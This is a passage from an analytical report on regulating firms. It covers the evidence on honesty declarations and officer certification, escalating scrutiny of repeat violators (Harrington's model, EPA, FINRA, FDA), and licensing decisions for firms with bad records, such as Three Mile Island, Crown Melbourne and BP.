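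Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect of signing first. One study repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people. The two groups' reported scores differed by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with about one in the original, a very large effect. All five original authors co-wrote the new paper.

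Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists who check published research, concluded that someone had fabricated the insurance data, though it could not tell from the file who had done it. Customers' mileage was spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their odometer readings without rounding them, and half of the earlier readings were near-copies of the other half in a different font. The journal published its notice, *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021), in September.

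Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later questioned the first laboratory study too. Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after investigating her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Fox News' *Harvard revokes professor's tenure in rare move amid data manipulation allegations* reported that she maintains her innocence.

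The failed replications concern where people sign, so they leave open whether a declaration is better than none. The largest test of that question is an experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent tax on whatever they reported. They could lie without repercussions, and about a quarter did. The researchers compared 21 oaths with no oath.

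*Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that ten of the oaths worked and eleven did not. The best one, a promise to report income from the sorting task honestly, cut the tax lost from 21 to 11.6 per cent. Oaths about being an honest person had no effect. Across all the oaths, the ratio of reported to actual income rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points, according to *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (IESE Business School, 2025). Typing out the best oath worked better than ticking a box. Swearing just before reporting worked slightly better than swearing earlier, but that difference could have been due to chance.

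Other experiments also suggest that oaths and signed statements reduce dishonesty, but their evidence is weaker. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, the average effect across seven preregistered studies was only 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of them the oath increased dishonesty. *Collective Honesty?* reports that 2 of 20 people who signed a statement at the top of a form inflated their results, against 9 of 23 who signed nothing. With so few people, the difference could easily be an overestimate.

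Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has also tested this on real businesses. In a 12-month randomised trial, companies were shown an honesty declaration before they filled in their VAT returns. *Digital Prompts* (2023), a set of slides, credits the declaration with more than £200 million in extra tax from 1.5 million businesses, or about £130 each. That would be a large gain for a change that cost almost nothing. But the declaration also reminded businesses that they could face fines and prosecution, so the trial can't show whether the promise or the threat raised the extra tax. HMRC was by then developing the design with Dan Ariely, a co-author of the retracted paper, and independent researchers should check the figures before other regulators rely on them. HMRC's *Upfront Honesty Declaration* reports 20 interviews about what business people thought of the declaration,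 which can't show how much tax it raised.

### Why officers are different

The laboratory studies are a weak guide to what officers will do. Kristal and colleagues never put more than about $50 at stake, whereas an officer may be protecting a bonus, a licence or a career. People in Zickfeld's game also knew how much they had earned, but an officer signing for a plant with hundreds of staff may not know whether the statement is true. Even an honest officer can sign a false statement if the bad news never reached her.

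When officers lie, it is mostly for their company, which may be easier to excuse than lying for themselves. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that an oath cut the share of dishonest messages that future managers sent in a game from 56 to 41 per cent, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The oath was much better at preventing lies that helped the sender at the other player's expense than lies that helped both players. An executive who thinks a false report protects her colleagues' jobs and harms nobody may see her lie as the second kind, which the oath did less to prevent.

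Zickfeld's team thought that specific oaths worked because they made it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. A company lawyer's job is often to make the wording less specific, for example by changing "we tested every alarm" to "we maintain a programme of alarm testing". It can also be harder to get a personal declaration when a professional adviser files the form. HMRC found that making taxpayers type their names worked slightly better than a tick box, but dropped the idea after professional bodies objected to its use where agents file the return, according to *Developing HMRC's digital prompts* by ICAEW, itself a professional body for accountants.

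Unlike most laboratory oaths, real certificates can carry a penalty for lying. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* notes that this makes the effect of the promise itself hard to measure outside the laboratory. Regulators should write the wording themselves, make it specific, and ask for the signature close to the facts it covers. There is little evidence that the signature will do much beyond that.

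### How certification fails

The most common weakness in these statements is a phrase like "to the best of my knowledge". Officers reasonably ask for it, because nobody can personally check every valve. But it also gives them a reason not to ask about leaks, since an officer who doesn't know about them can sign honestly. The air-permit wording is better because it requires the officer to make a reasonable inquiry before forming her belief. A regulator can also require her to describe in a paragraph whom she asked, which records she sampled and what she found. If she invents any of that, she is lying about her own actions and can't claim she didn't know.

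Officers also protect themselves by having subordinates certify their own parts of the filing. This can be useful, since it shows who knew what and gives the checking to people who can do it. But errors add up. If forty managers each sign a section that has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole filing is right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. Also, no one certifies what falls between the sections. The engineer at North Anna could have honestly signed a statement about his own work, because he didn't see why the fault mattered. The senior officer therefore needs to sample the sections herself and ask what nobody has covered.

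Certification can also create scapegoats. A company may assign the signing to someone with a senior title but no power over the budget, then fire that person when the filing proves false. The law can limit this by requiring the signer to have the power to spend money and stop work, and by keeping the company liable whoever signs. But if the personal risk is too high, careful people will refuse the post and the company will fill it with someone less cautious.

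Prosecutions are rare when the crime depends on what the signer knew. The Justice Department's final memorandum on North Anna, in 1977, recommended against prosecuting VEPCO for failing to disclose the fault there. Knowledge is easier to prove if the signer has to repeat the claim in person. In a 1995 FCC case about a false answer on a renewal form, a judge treated the applicant's false testimony at the hearing as further proof that the answer was not a rushed mistake.

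Suppose that inspectors uncover one false certificate in five, and that prosecutors can prove the signer knew it was false in one in ten of those cases. A dishonest signer then faces a 2 per cent chance of conviction, so a long maximum sentence probably won't deter him much. His chance of some penalty could be closer to 20 per cent if the regulator can also bar him from signing again, or add conditions to the company's licence, whenever it finds a false certificate that he cannot explain. Those penalties are much milder than prison, but Tarn Valley's head of operations would have good reason to expect them.

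## Increasing scrutiny of repeat offenders

A regulator that catches a firm breaking the rules will usually leave it in business and watch it more closely. Economists have explained why this escalating scrutiny can make firms comply even when fines are small.

### Harrington's two groups

The theory began with a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper, the agency rarely pursued the violators it found, and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small next to the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that they might do so because of how the regulator would treat them afterwards.

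*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a model in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit firms in group 1 and fine them little or nothing, but a firm they catch violating moves to group 2, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. A firm in group 2 pays the fine and stays there if inspectors catch it violating again, but has a chance of returning to group 1 if they find it complying.

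A firm in group 2 will comply if

c ≤ p₂F₂ + βp₂u(V₁ − V₂)

Here c is the cost of complying for one period, p₂ is the chance of an inspection in that period, and F₂ is the fine, so p₂F₂ is the expected fine for violating. The rest of the right-hand side is the value of the chance to return to group 1, which the firm gives up if it violates. The probability that the regulator returns a firm to group 1 after a clean inspection is u. V₁ and V₂ are the values to the firm, over all future periods, of being in group 1 and group 2. The discount factor β is the value today of a dollar next period.

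Suppose complying costs 10 per period. The fine is 0 in group 1 and 10 in group 2, and the chance of an inspection is 0.1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. A firm in group 2 that passes an inspection always returns to group 1 (u = 1), and β is 0.95. The expected fine in group 2 is only 5, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate.

To find V₁ − V₂, suppose the firm violates in group 1 and complies in group 2, and call its total discounted costs C₁ if it starts in group 1 and C₂ if it starts in group 2:

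C₁ = 0.95 × (0.9C₁ + 0.1C₂)

C₂ = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5C₁ + 0.5C₂)

The solution is about 30.6 for C₁ and 46.8 for C₂, so being in group 1 is worth 16.1 more to the firm. The right-hand side of the condition is 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 × 16.1, or about 12.7. This exceeds the cost of complying, 10, so the firm complies in group 2 even though the expected fine is half that cost. Economists call this leverage. With these numbers, it induces compliance in any firm whose cost of complying is below about 21, more than four times the expected fine.

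In group 1 the same firm violates, because complying would only spare it the risk of a transfer to group 2, and avoiding that risk is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 16.1, or about 1.5. In each period the firm has a 10 per cent chance of moving from group 1 to group 2 and a 50 per cent chance of moving back, so it spends five-sixths of its time in group 1 and complies only in the remaining sixth.

That is a poor compliance rate, but the regulator achieves it by inspecting this firm in only one period out of six on average. If it used the same inspection rate for every firm and kept the fine at 10, it would have to inspect in every period before this firm found it worthwhile to comply at all.

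The regulator can do better by making it harder to leave group 2. If it released only one in three firms that passed an inspection, a firm would still comply while in group 2 and would stay there longer. It would comply 37.5 per cent of the time, with an inspection in one period out of four. But if the chance of release fell below about 30 per cent, the firm would stop complying, because leaving group 2 would no longer be worth the cost of compliance.

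The model has a serious limitation for dangerous technology, because nothing happens to the firm until inspectors first catch it. In the example this takes ten periods on average, and the firm violates throughout. If each period of violation carried a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, the chance of a disaster before the first inspection would be about 9 per cent. Escalation therefore saves inspections but can't prevent a first catastrophe. To give the firm a reason to comply in group 1, the expected fine there has to cover the cost of complying. With a one in ten chance of inspection, the fine would have to be 100.

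A regulator should reserve escalating scrutiny of repeat offenders for violations that it can safely discover late. It needs to inspect every firm frequently, including those with perfect records, for violations that could cause a disaster the first time.

### A laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose between complying and violating for small sums of money. In the most useful comparison, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in group 2 was 150. The model predicts that everyone in group 2 will comply if a clean inspection gives them a 90 per cent chance of release, and that nobody will if the chance is 10 per cent.

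Students in group 2 violated 37 per cent of the time when release was likely and 49 per cent when it was unlikely. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but far smaller than the model predicts. In group 1, where violating was more profitable, students violated between 86 and 89 per cent of the time. Cason and Gangadharan got a better fit by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. Risk aversion did not explain the results.

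The students earned a median of $12.75, and a company with lawyers and a budget may calculate more carefully. Still, the result suggests that if inspection rates and fines are set so that firms only just prefer to comply, many would violate anyway, so a regulator should leave a generous margin.

### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

In 2011, a valve that should have stayed open was closed during work at a large Texas oil refinery. Pressure built up, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. Regulators classed the refinery as a high priority violator. The next year, they fined it twice as much for a minor release as they had for similar releases before the leak. More releases and fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

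This is a working example of escalating scrutiny, with a trigger, steps and a way out. During those years a plant became a high priority violator if it met one of fifteen criteria. Some were single serious failures, such as not getting a required permit, but one covered "a chronic or recalcitrant violator". The status brought more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. To lose it, a plant had to resolve every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have triggered the status. The EPA also kept a "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, which reporters obtained and published. In 2014 the agency narrowed the criteria and dropped the list.

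*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. The data are quarterly records for 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors, from the start of 2007 to the autumn of 2013, according to an earlier working paper that was later revised as Blundell et al. (2018).

| Status of plant | Share of records | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine in a quarter | Chance of a violation in a quarter |
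|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 95.6% | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary violator | 2.8% | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 1.5% | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

These averages alone can't show that escalation works, or even that it accounts for all of the increase in fines, since high priority violators may have worse violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore modeled the plants' decisions. They first estimated how regulators treat a plant, given its record, industry and region. They then estimated the costs of investment, fines and high priority status that would explain when plants actually invested in pollution control. Finally, they simulated what the same plants would do under different fines.

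In the published version, fining all violators the same amount, while collecting the same total, raises pollution damage by 164 per cent. Keeping damage constant under equal fines would require collecting 519 per cent more. In the working paper's simulation, the share of plants in high priority status rises from 1.3 to 30 per cent when fines stop escalating, because many plants put off repairs.

That is a large effect, but it depends heavily on the assumption that costs vary between plants. In a simpler version of the working paper's model, where every plant faces the same costs, the damage rises from $1.54 million to $1.87 million per plant each quarter, or about 21 per cent. The version with varying costs fits the plants' repeated investments better and is more realistic, since repairs surely cost some plants more than others. But its estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 12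 percentage points on that 30 per cent share.

The simulation also keeps sending more inspectors to plants with worse records. It removes only the escalation of fines and the cost of the high priority label itself, so it is better evidence for escalating penalties than for escalating inspections. The model also treats violations as accidents that a plant decides whether to fix, which fits a leaking valve but not a manager who falsifies the log.

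Further escalation seems to add little. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage only from $1.51 million to $1.47 million per plant each quarter. Fining every violator for the full extra damage it caused would have cut pollution by 13 per cent, but fines would have been about 180 times as high. Regulators could hardly impose fines that high, given legal caps and the risk of bankrupting plants.

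Other studies have had more mixed results. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and found that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect on compliance. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, partly because other plants learned that the regulator was serious. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect. Cason and Gangadharan also cite a 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, in which inspections deterred later violations only slightly. An escalating system that begins with only warning letters and extra inspections may therefore accomplish little unless firms believe that a fine or a restriction will come next.

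### Why a second violation should cost more

It isn't obvious that a regulator should consider a firm's history when setting a penalty. In the simplest economic theory of punishment, the penalty depends on the harm and the chance of getting caught. If a firm's second leak does the same harm as its first and is equally likely to be caught, the fine should be the same under this theory.

One reason to depart from this is that regulators can't raise fines without limit. Suppose a firm would go bankrupt if it paid more than $60,000. If the regulator takes all of that for the first leak, it can't threaten another fine for the second. Charging $10,000 for the first leaves $50,000 to deter another. But a $10,000 fine does less to prevent the first leak, the same weakness as in Harrington's group 1.

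Blundell and colleagues emphasise that plants differ in ways the regulator can't see or can't take into account. EPA policy, for example, requires similar penalties for similar violators and does not let officials adjust them for each plant's compliance costs. If fines start low and rise, a plant with cheap repairs makes them early, and a plant with expensive repairs waits until the fines make them worthwhile. A low fine for everyone would never get the second plant to make its repairs, and a high one would charge the first plant more than necessary. This is probably why their estimate is so much larger when costs vary.

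Repeated violations are also evidence that a firm is careless. Suppose that one firm in ten is careless, and that an inspection finds a violation at 30 per cent of careless firms and 5 per cent of careful ones. After one bad inspection, the chance that the firm is careless is 40 per cent, so a regulator that took severe action at that point would more often than not be acting against a careful firm. After two bad inspections, if the results are independent, the chance is 80 per cent. After a second violation, the firm also can no longer claim that it didn't know the rule.

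The saving in inspections doesn't by itself justify treating violators worse, so the case for using a firm's record has to rest on limits on fines, differences between firms and what repeated violations reveal. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) derives the two-group scheme that needs the fewest inspections. It moves firms into the closely watched group at random, whatever their record, and lets them out only after a clean inspection. In a laboratory comparison that Cason and Gangadharan describe, this scheme needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's. But it never inspects firms in the other group, which would be reckless with a reactor, and most people would think it unfair to put a firm under close watch by lottery.

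Firms might object that the regulator is punishing them twice for the first violation. That objection has some force against higher fines but much less against extra inspections, because inspectors have to visit some firms anyway and a firm that now complies loses only some staff time. But more inspections find more violations, so a regulator that counts violations without dividing by the number of inspections could keep a careful firm under scrutiny indefinitely.

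### Restricted brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* explains its restricted-firm rule, which took effect in January 2022. Each year FINRA counts six things for every firm: findings against the firm, pending cases against the firm, findings against its brokers, pending cases against its brokers, brokers who left earlier jobs after allegations or came under internal review there, and brokers who used to work for firms that FINRA has expelled. It divides each count by the firm's number of brokers and compares the result with a threshold for firms of similar size.

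A firm triggers the rule if it reaches two of the thresholds and has at least two recorded events. One of those thresholds must concern findings or expelled firms, so accusations alone aren't enough. Findings count for five years. A firm with four brokers would reach the findings threshold if its brokers had two findings against them in that time. A firm with 100 brokers reaches the threshold for expelled firms if three of its brokers came from such firms.

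The trigger only starts a review. FINRA staff first check whether the figures include duplicates or minor procedural matters, and whether the firm has already fixed the problem. If the firm still looks risky, it has to persuade FINRA that it doesn't belong in the restricted category. Otherwise it must follow special conditions, and usually has to deposit money in an account it can't withdraw from without FINRA's consent. FINRA sets the deposit high enough to change the firm's behaviour without putting it out of business. The firm can ask for a hearing, but most of the restrictions apply until the hearing officer decides, though it owes only part of a first deposit during that time. If the firm ignores its obligations, FINRA can suspend or cancel its membership on seven days' notice.

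FINRA repeats the process every year. A firm that no longer meets the criteria is freed from the conditions but still needs FINRA's permission to withdraw its deposit. Under *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations*, there is a presumption that FINRA will agree if customers have no large pending claims or unpaid awards against the firm. A firm that still meets the criteria normally keeps the same obligations for another year.

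The rule is in use, and FINRA (2026) issued a hearing decision in a restricted-firm case in June 2026. When FINRA adopted the rule, it said it believed the cost of a deposit was likely to change how firms behave. Comparing restricted firms with those just below the thresholds would be a good way to check whether it does.

### Suspended drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responds in escalating steps to companies that submit unreliable data. It adopted this approach after a scandal in the generic-drug industry. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic-drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

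FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* tells staff how to respond. It usually applies when there is evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. These acts include bribery and fraud, but also repeated errors caused by incompetence or poor procedures. The policy does not use the distinction the South Texas licensing board drew between competence and character. This makes sense for its purpose, because reviewers can't rely on bad data, whatever the cause.

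Investigators first establish how far the problem extends. The agency can then stop scientific review of one, several or all of the company's applications. It inspects the company, examines the results of an independent audit and comments on the company's plan to correct its procedures. The agency resumes review once it is satisfied, but can make exceptions for particular applications before then. Although the process involves no fine, the company has a strong reason to cooperate because it can't market a drug that the agency won't review.

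In *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991), FDA asks a company that wants to be released from increased scrutiny to cooperate with federal investigations, identify everyone who was or may have been involved in the wrongdoing, and carry out a credible internal review. The agency does not accept that review as a substitute for its own.

Companies stay on the list for no fixed term. According to FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, Diagnostic Products Corporation was on it for about 18 months, PLUS Orthopedics for more than three years, Applied Biotech for more than five and Hill Dermaceuticals for ten. In February 2009 the agency added a plant in India belonging to the drug maker Ranbaxy, and the plant is still listed. The agency believes that five of the eleven companies on the list have gone out of business.

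These figures don't show whether the agency is slow or the companies haven't done the work. A company may also decide that an old plant isn't worth saving. But for a small firm with one product, a suspension of several years can amount to a refusal, and the agency should have to justify it as carefully as it would a refusal.

### How firms reset their status

Some firms can escape escalating scrutiny without changing much. The first time a brokerage firm meets FINRA's criteria, it can dismiss enough brokers within 30 business days to fall below them. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a firm with ten brokers, four of whom have one finding each. The firm's score is 0.4, and the threshold is 0.2. If it dismisses three of the four, its score falls to 0.1 and FINRA closes the case for that year.

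Letting the three brokers go could improve the firm if they were the problem, but the managers who hired them are still there. FINRA limits this tactic in several ways. The firm can't rehire the brokers for a year, can't hire brokers with clean records to dilute its score, and can use the option only once. The findings against the brokers also count against the next firm that employs them. Before closing the case, FINRA might reasonably also ask how the firm came to hire them.

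A firm can also close and reopen under another name, as the trucking companies did. FINRA's measure of brokers from expelled firms is a partial defence, because a firm that reapplies under a new name often keeps its old staff. Applying the measure is easier than searching for hidden owners, although it also counts brokers who did nothing wrong at the expelled firm. The locked deposit helps too, because a firm that gives up its FINRA membership still can't withdraw the money without permission.

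The most common way for a firm to reset its record is to comply for just long enough. The firm in Harrington's model complies in group 2 until it passes an inspection, then starts violating again. The regulator can make this less attractive by requiring several clean inspections before releasing a firm from group 2, and by sending a firm that soon reoffends straight to a higher step. The EPA's high priority criterion for chronic violators similarly lets the agency act on a pattern of violations when the latest one might not be enough.

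Permanent scrutiny of the worst offenders can backfire when inspections are inaccurate. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a model by the economist Greenberg with a third group for habitual offenders that firms can't leave. It reduces violations dramatically as long as inspectors never make mistakes. But if they sometimes classify a compliant firm as a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. This removes both the saving in inspections and any advantage of having a good record.

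Tarn Valley Isotopes, the invented company whose part-owner once lost a waste permit, began with two years of doubled inspections. A fixed term is simple and gives the company certainty, but it ends on the same date whether or not the inspections go well. A better licence would end the extra inspections after, say, four clean ones in a row, at least one of them unannounced, and would restart the count if the log was found to be incomplete. Inspections of rooms where a mistake could kill someone would remain as frequent as before.

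## Deciding on an applicant with a bad record

When a firm that has been under close watch applies for a licence or a renewal, the regulator has to decide whether watching it is enough. The regulator can refuse the application or grant a licence that is narrower, shorter or more closely supervised than the one the firm asked for.

### Between grant and refusal

Licence conditions work best when the regulator knows what went wrong and can easily check whether the company has fixed it. If a company kept poor leak logs, its licence can require an electronic log that inspectors can read remotely. A condition to "improve its safety culture" does little, because nobody can tell when the company has broken it.

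A shorter licence term makes sense when time will settle the doubts about an applicant. American law lets the FCC renew a broadcaster's licence for less than the full period, so the station has to defend its record again sooner. A short term is a poor choice for a plant that needs expensive repairs, because an owner who may lose the licence in two years has less reason to buy equipment that lasts twenty.

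Removing named people makes sense if the misconduct was theirs and the rest of the firm neither ordered nor tolerated it. The ban should cover any job with influence over the licensed work, including consultancy, and the firm should need the regulator's consent to bring any of them back.

An outside monitor suits a large firm whose misconduct happened where inspectors rarely look. The firm usually pays the monitor, so the regulator should approve the choice of monitor and receive its reports directly. Some monitors can only recommend changes, while others can give orders.

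A bond is money that the firm loses if it breaks the rules or leaves damage behind. It suits harm that money can repair, such as an abandoned strip mine, but no reactor company could post a bond large enough to cover a meltdown. A bond still works if the owners close the firm and start another.

Staged permission lets a firm start small and expand if the results are good. It suits work where early failures do limited harm and small-scale performance is a fair guide to full-scale performance.

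Debarment excludes a firm for a set period, usually from government contracts. It suits a government that can buy from someone else. The firm should have a way to regain eligibility, because otherwise it has little reason to reform and a strong incentive to reapply under a new name.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

When Unit 2 at Three Mile Island partly melted down on 28 March 1979, Unit 1 was already shut for refuelling. In July the NRC ordered it to stay shut until a hearing settled whether Metropolitan Edison, which ran both reactors, could operate it safely. The agency expected a licensing board to decide within a year of the hearing order, but the proceeding lasted almost six years, partly because damaging facts about the company kept coming out.

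The worst concerned leak rates. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, alleged that staff had falsified tests of how fast cooling water was escaping from the reactor system. An accurate result above the limit could have forced the company to shut down for repairs. A federal grand jury found that the falsification ran from October 1978 until the day of the accident, according to *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Prosecutors brought eleven charges in 1983. The company pleaded guilty to one and no contest to six, and a court convicted it in February 1984. Operators had meanwhile cheated on their licensing exams.

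By then Metropolitan Edison no longer ran the plant. Its parent, General Public Utilities (GPU), had transferred the job to a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, in January 1982. In 1983 GPU Nuclear promised to keep Unit 2's former operators from running Unit 1, with one exception. It also moved its president to non-nuclear work and agreed to appoint three outside directors, who would form a safety committee with its own staff. The NRC later turned the promises about operators and directors into licence conditions.

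On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow a restart. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), they accepted that the old management had failed, but said they had to judge the company that would now run the plant. Of its 435 key staff, 235 had joined GPU after the accident and 100 had worked elsewhere in the group, which leaves about 100 from Metropolitan Edison. The training department had grown from 7 people to 55. The agency's staff had once proposed limiting the reactor to 25 per cent power, with inspectors present around the clock, until the new safety committee was working. The commissioners decided that concerns about the company's integrity did not justify either measure. They required the company to raise power in stages, but only because the plant had stood idle for six years.

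James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, thought his colleagues had treated each scandal separately and missed the pattern. In his view, GPU Nuclear had dealt with the exam cheating only when it could no longer deny the problem and the restart was at risk. He also pointed out that the leak-rate tests had never had a complete public investigation, so nobody knew how far up the responsibility went. This seems the strongest objection to the decision, because a regulator that relies on removing the guilty people has to know who they are. The majority answered that the US Attorney had cleared GPU Nuclear's upper management, but the commissioners did not have access to the evidence behind that conclusion.

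Opponents of the restart lost in court, and the reactor started again in October 1985. It ran without a serious accident until 2019, when a later owner closed it because it was losing money. This record is weak evidence that the company had reformed, because most American reactors have never had a serious accident.

### Crown Melbourne

Crown Melbourne holds an exclusive licence to run the casino in Melbourne. In February 2021 an inquiry in New South Wales found its sister company unfit to run a casino in that state, partly because of money laundering in Melbourne. Victoria then set up a royal commission, which found Crown Melbourne unsuitable that October. *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), published by the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission, lists the royal commission's findings. Crown had encouraged customers to gamble beyond their means, helped or ignored money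 launderers, underpaid casino tax and given regulators false information.

The royal commission nevertheless recommended letting Crown keep operating for two years under supervision. The commission thought the company had the will and capacity to reform, and that Victoria would benefit if it did, GGRAsia reported. From January 2022 a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, oversaw the casino. He could direct its operations if necessary, according to the Office of the Special Manager.

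Victoria also changed what would happen if the evidence was unclear. Crown's licence would lapse automatically unless the VGCCC was "clearly satisfied" at the end that Crown was suitable and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest. Meanwhile, the regulator prepared to bring in another operator, at Crown's expense.

Over the next two years the VGCCC fined Crown A$250 million, and a federal court ordered Crown Melbourne and its sister casino in Perth to pay another A$450 million over money laundering controls. The American investment firm Blackstone bought the parent company. The former executive chairman, whose influence the royal commission had blamed for some of the failures, gave up his stake. A new law required most of Crown Melbourne's directors to be independent, and another made it an offence to let Australian residents play gaming machines without a registered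 account and preset limits.

On 13 March 2024 the VGCCC found Crown suitable. The special manager had reported no evidence of systemic misconduct since his appointment. According to the VGCCC's *Special Manager's Final Report* (2023), he had also made Crown adopt a three-year plan, which he thought it needed to have a realistic prospect of lasting change. His term ended on 30 June 2024, and the regulator said it would order Crown to carry out the plan and report on its progress.

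The decision therefore rested partly on things Crown had yet to do. The rules on machine gambling had been in force for only about three months, and they would not cover table games until December 2025. The VGCCC also admitted that Crown had not behaved like a suitable company immediately after the royal commission, so its good record was shorter than two years. "Clearly satisfied" seems a strong phrase to use on that evidence. The best defence of the decision is that the new laws made much of the old misconduct harder, whatever the company's character.

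### BP

When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, two BP subsidiaries were already on probation. One had pleaded guilty over 2006 oil spills at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, and the other over a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had disqualified both from federal contracts, but only for work at the sites where the violations happened. Those penalties did not apply to the third subsidiary that owned the well in the Gulf. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), which eventually settled the matter, gives the dates.

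On 15 November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to charges over the 11 deaths and to obstructing Congress. Thirteen days later EPA suspended the group from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity" (*BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government*, 2012). The suspension, a temporary exclusion that can lead to debarment, covered 25 BP companies, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014). It did not affect existing contracts. The government auctioned offshore oil leases on the day of the suspension. BP said it expected a draft agreement "soon", according to McGlinchey's law-firm alert *BP Temporarily Banned From New Contracts With U.S. Government*.

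The exclusion lasted almost 16 months. EPA upheld it in July 2013, and BP sued in August. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported BP in court. EPA proposed debarment in November. The two sides settled on 13 March 2014, shortly before a sale of Gulf leases covering more than 40 million acres, as PBS noted. BP dropped its lawsuit and could bid again.

The agreement was to last five years. BP's parent company guaranteed that its subsidiaries would comply, which closed the gap left by the earlier penalties. An independent auditor would check compliance, and an ethics monitor from the criminal case would also review BP's other American businesses. BP would be in breach if it refused to pay for changes its safety monitor required. But many clauses required BP to "continue" things it was already doing, including tying executives' bonuses to safety. On paper, the agreement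 gave EPA much more supervision but only modest change.

### When refusal is not credible

The burden-of-proof formula, which weighed the loss B from licensing a bad applicant against the loss G from refusing a sound one, ignored the cost of refusing a bad one. If nobody else can supply the service, the public loses G whether or not the firm is sound. With p as the probability that it is sound, refusal is then the better choice only if (1 − p)B is greater than G, or

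p < 1 − G/B

If B is 100 and G is 90, the regulator should refuse only when it is less than 10 per cent confident in the firm. If G is more than 100, the regulator should never refuse. A firm that can work this out has little reason to spend money on reform, and may try to make itself harder to replace.

One critic's filing in the NRC docket on restarting Three Mile Island complained that the agency had never seriously considered that "no" was an option. GPU, the plant's owner, told the commissioners that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million. The commissioners said that economics had played no part in their decision, and they did keep the reactor shut for six years. But they also believed that the law obliged them to lift the shutdown order once the original concerns were resolved. A board was still examining whether GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had misled a congressman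 about the accident. The commissioners promised action if he had, but ruled out closing the plant again.

A regulator can refuse a company without closing its reactor or casino if the law lets the regulator transfer the licence and someone else is able to take over. Even a very large plant can change hands, as when BP sold its Texas City refinery to Marathon in 2013. At Three Mile Island the change of operator was only partial, because GPU owned both the old and new operators and Dieckamp stayed on as GPU's president.

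A regulator can also lower G in the formula by putting in a manager to keep the service running while it looks for a new operator. If a step-in manager and a prepared successor cut G from 90 to 20, the regulator should refuse whenever it is less than 80 per cent confident in the firm. Victoria came closest to this. Its special manager had the power to direct the casino but left Crown's executives to run it, so the case does not show how well an outsider would have run it. The automatic cancellation and the work on a successor probably mattered more, because Crown could no longer count on the regulator's reluctance to act.

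A regulator can credibly threaten graduated conditions because they harm the public less than a refusal would. The EPA could exclude BP from new contracts for over a year without interrupting the fuel that the military was already buying. Fines are credible for the same reason, although a firm may decide that paying them is cheaper than reforming. But both measures leave the incumbent in place, so the regulator still needs a workable plan for replacing it.

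### Judging a claim of reform

Almost every applicant with a bad record will claim to have changed. Replacing managers is the easiest change to check, but also the easiest to overrate. A regulator should ask where the old managers went, who chose their replacements, and whether the replacements have the authority to spend money and stop work. Asselstine complained that GPU had moved some of the people responsible to other parts of the group, and that most of them faced no legal bar to returning. New managers answer to the same owners as the old ones, so they may soon face the same pressures.

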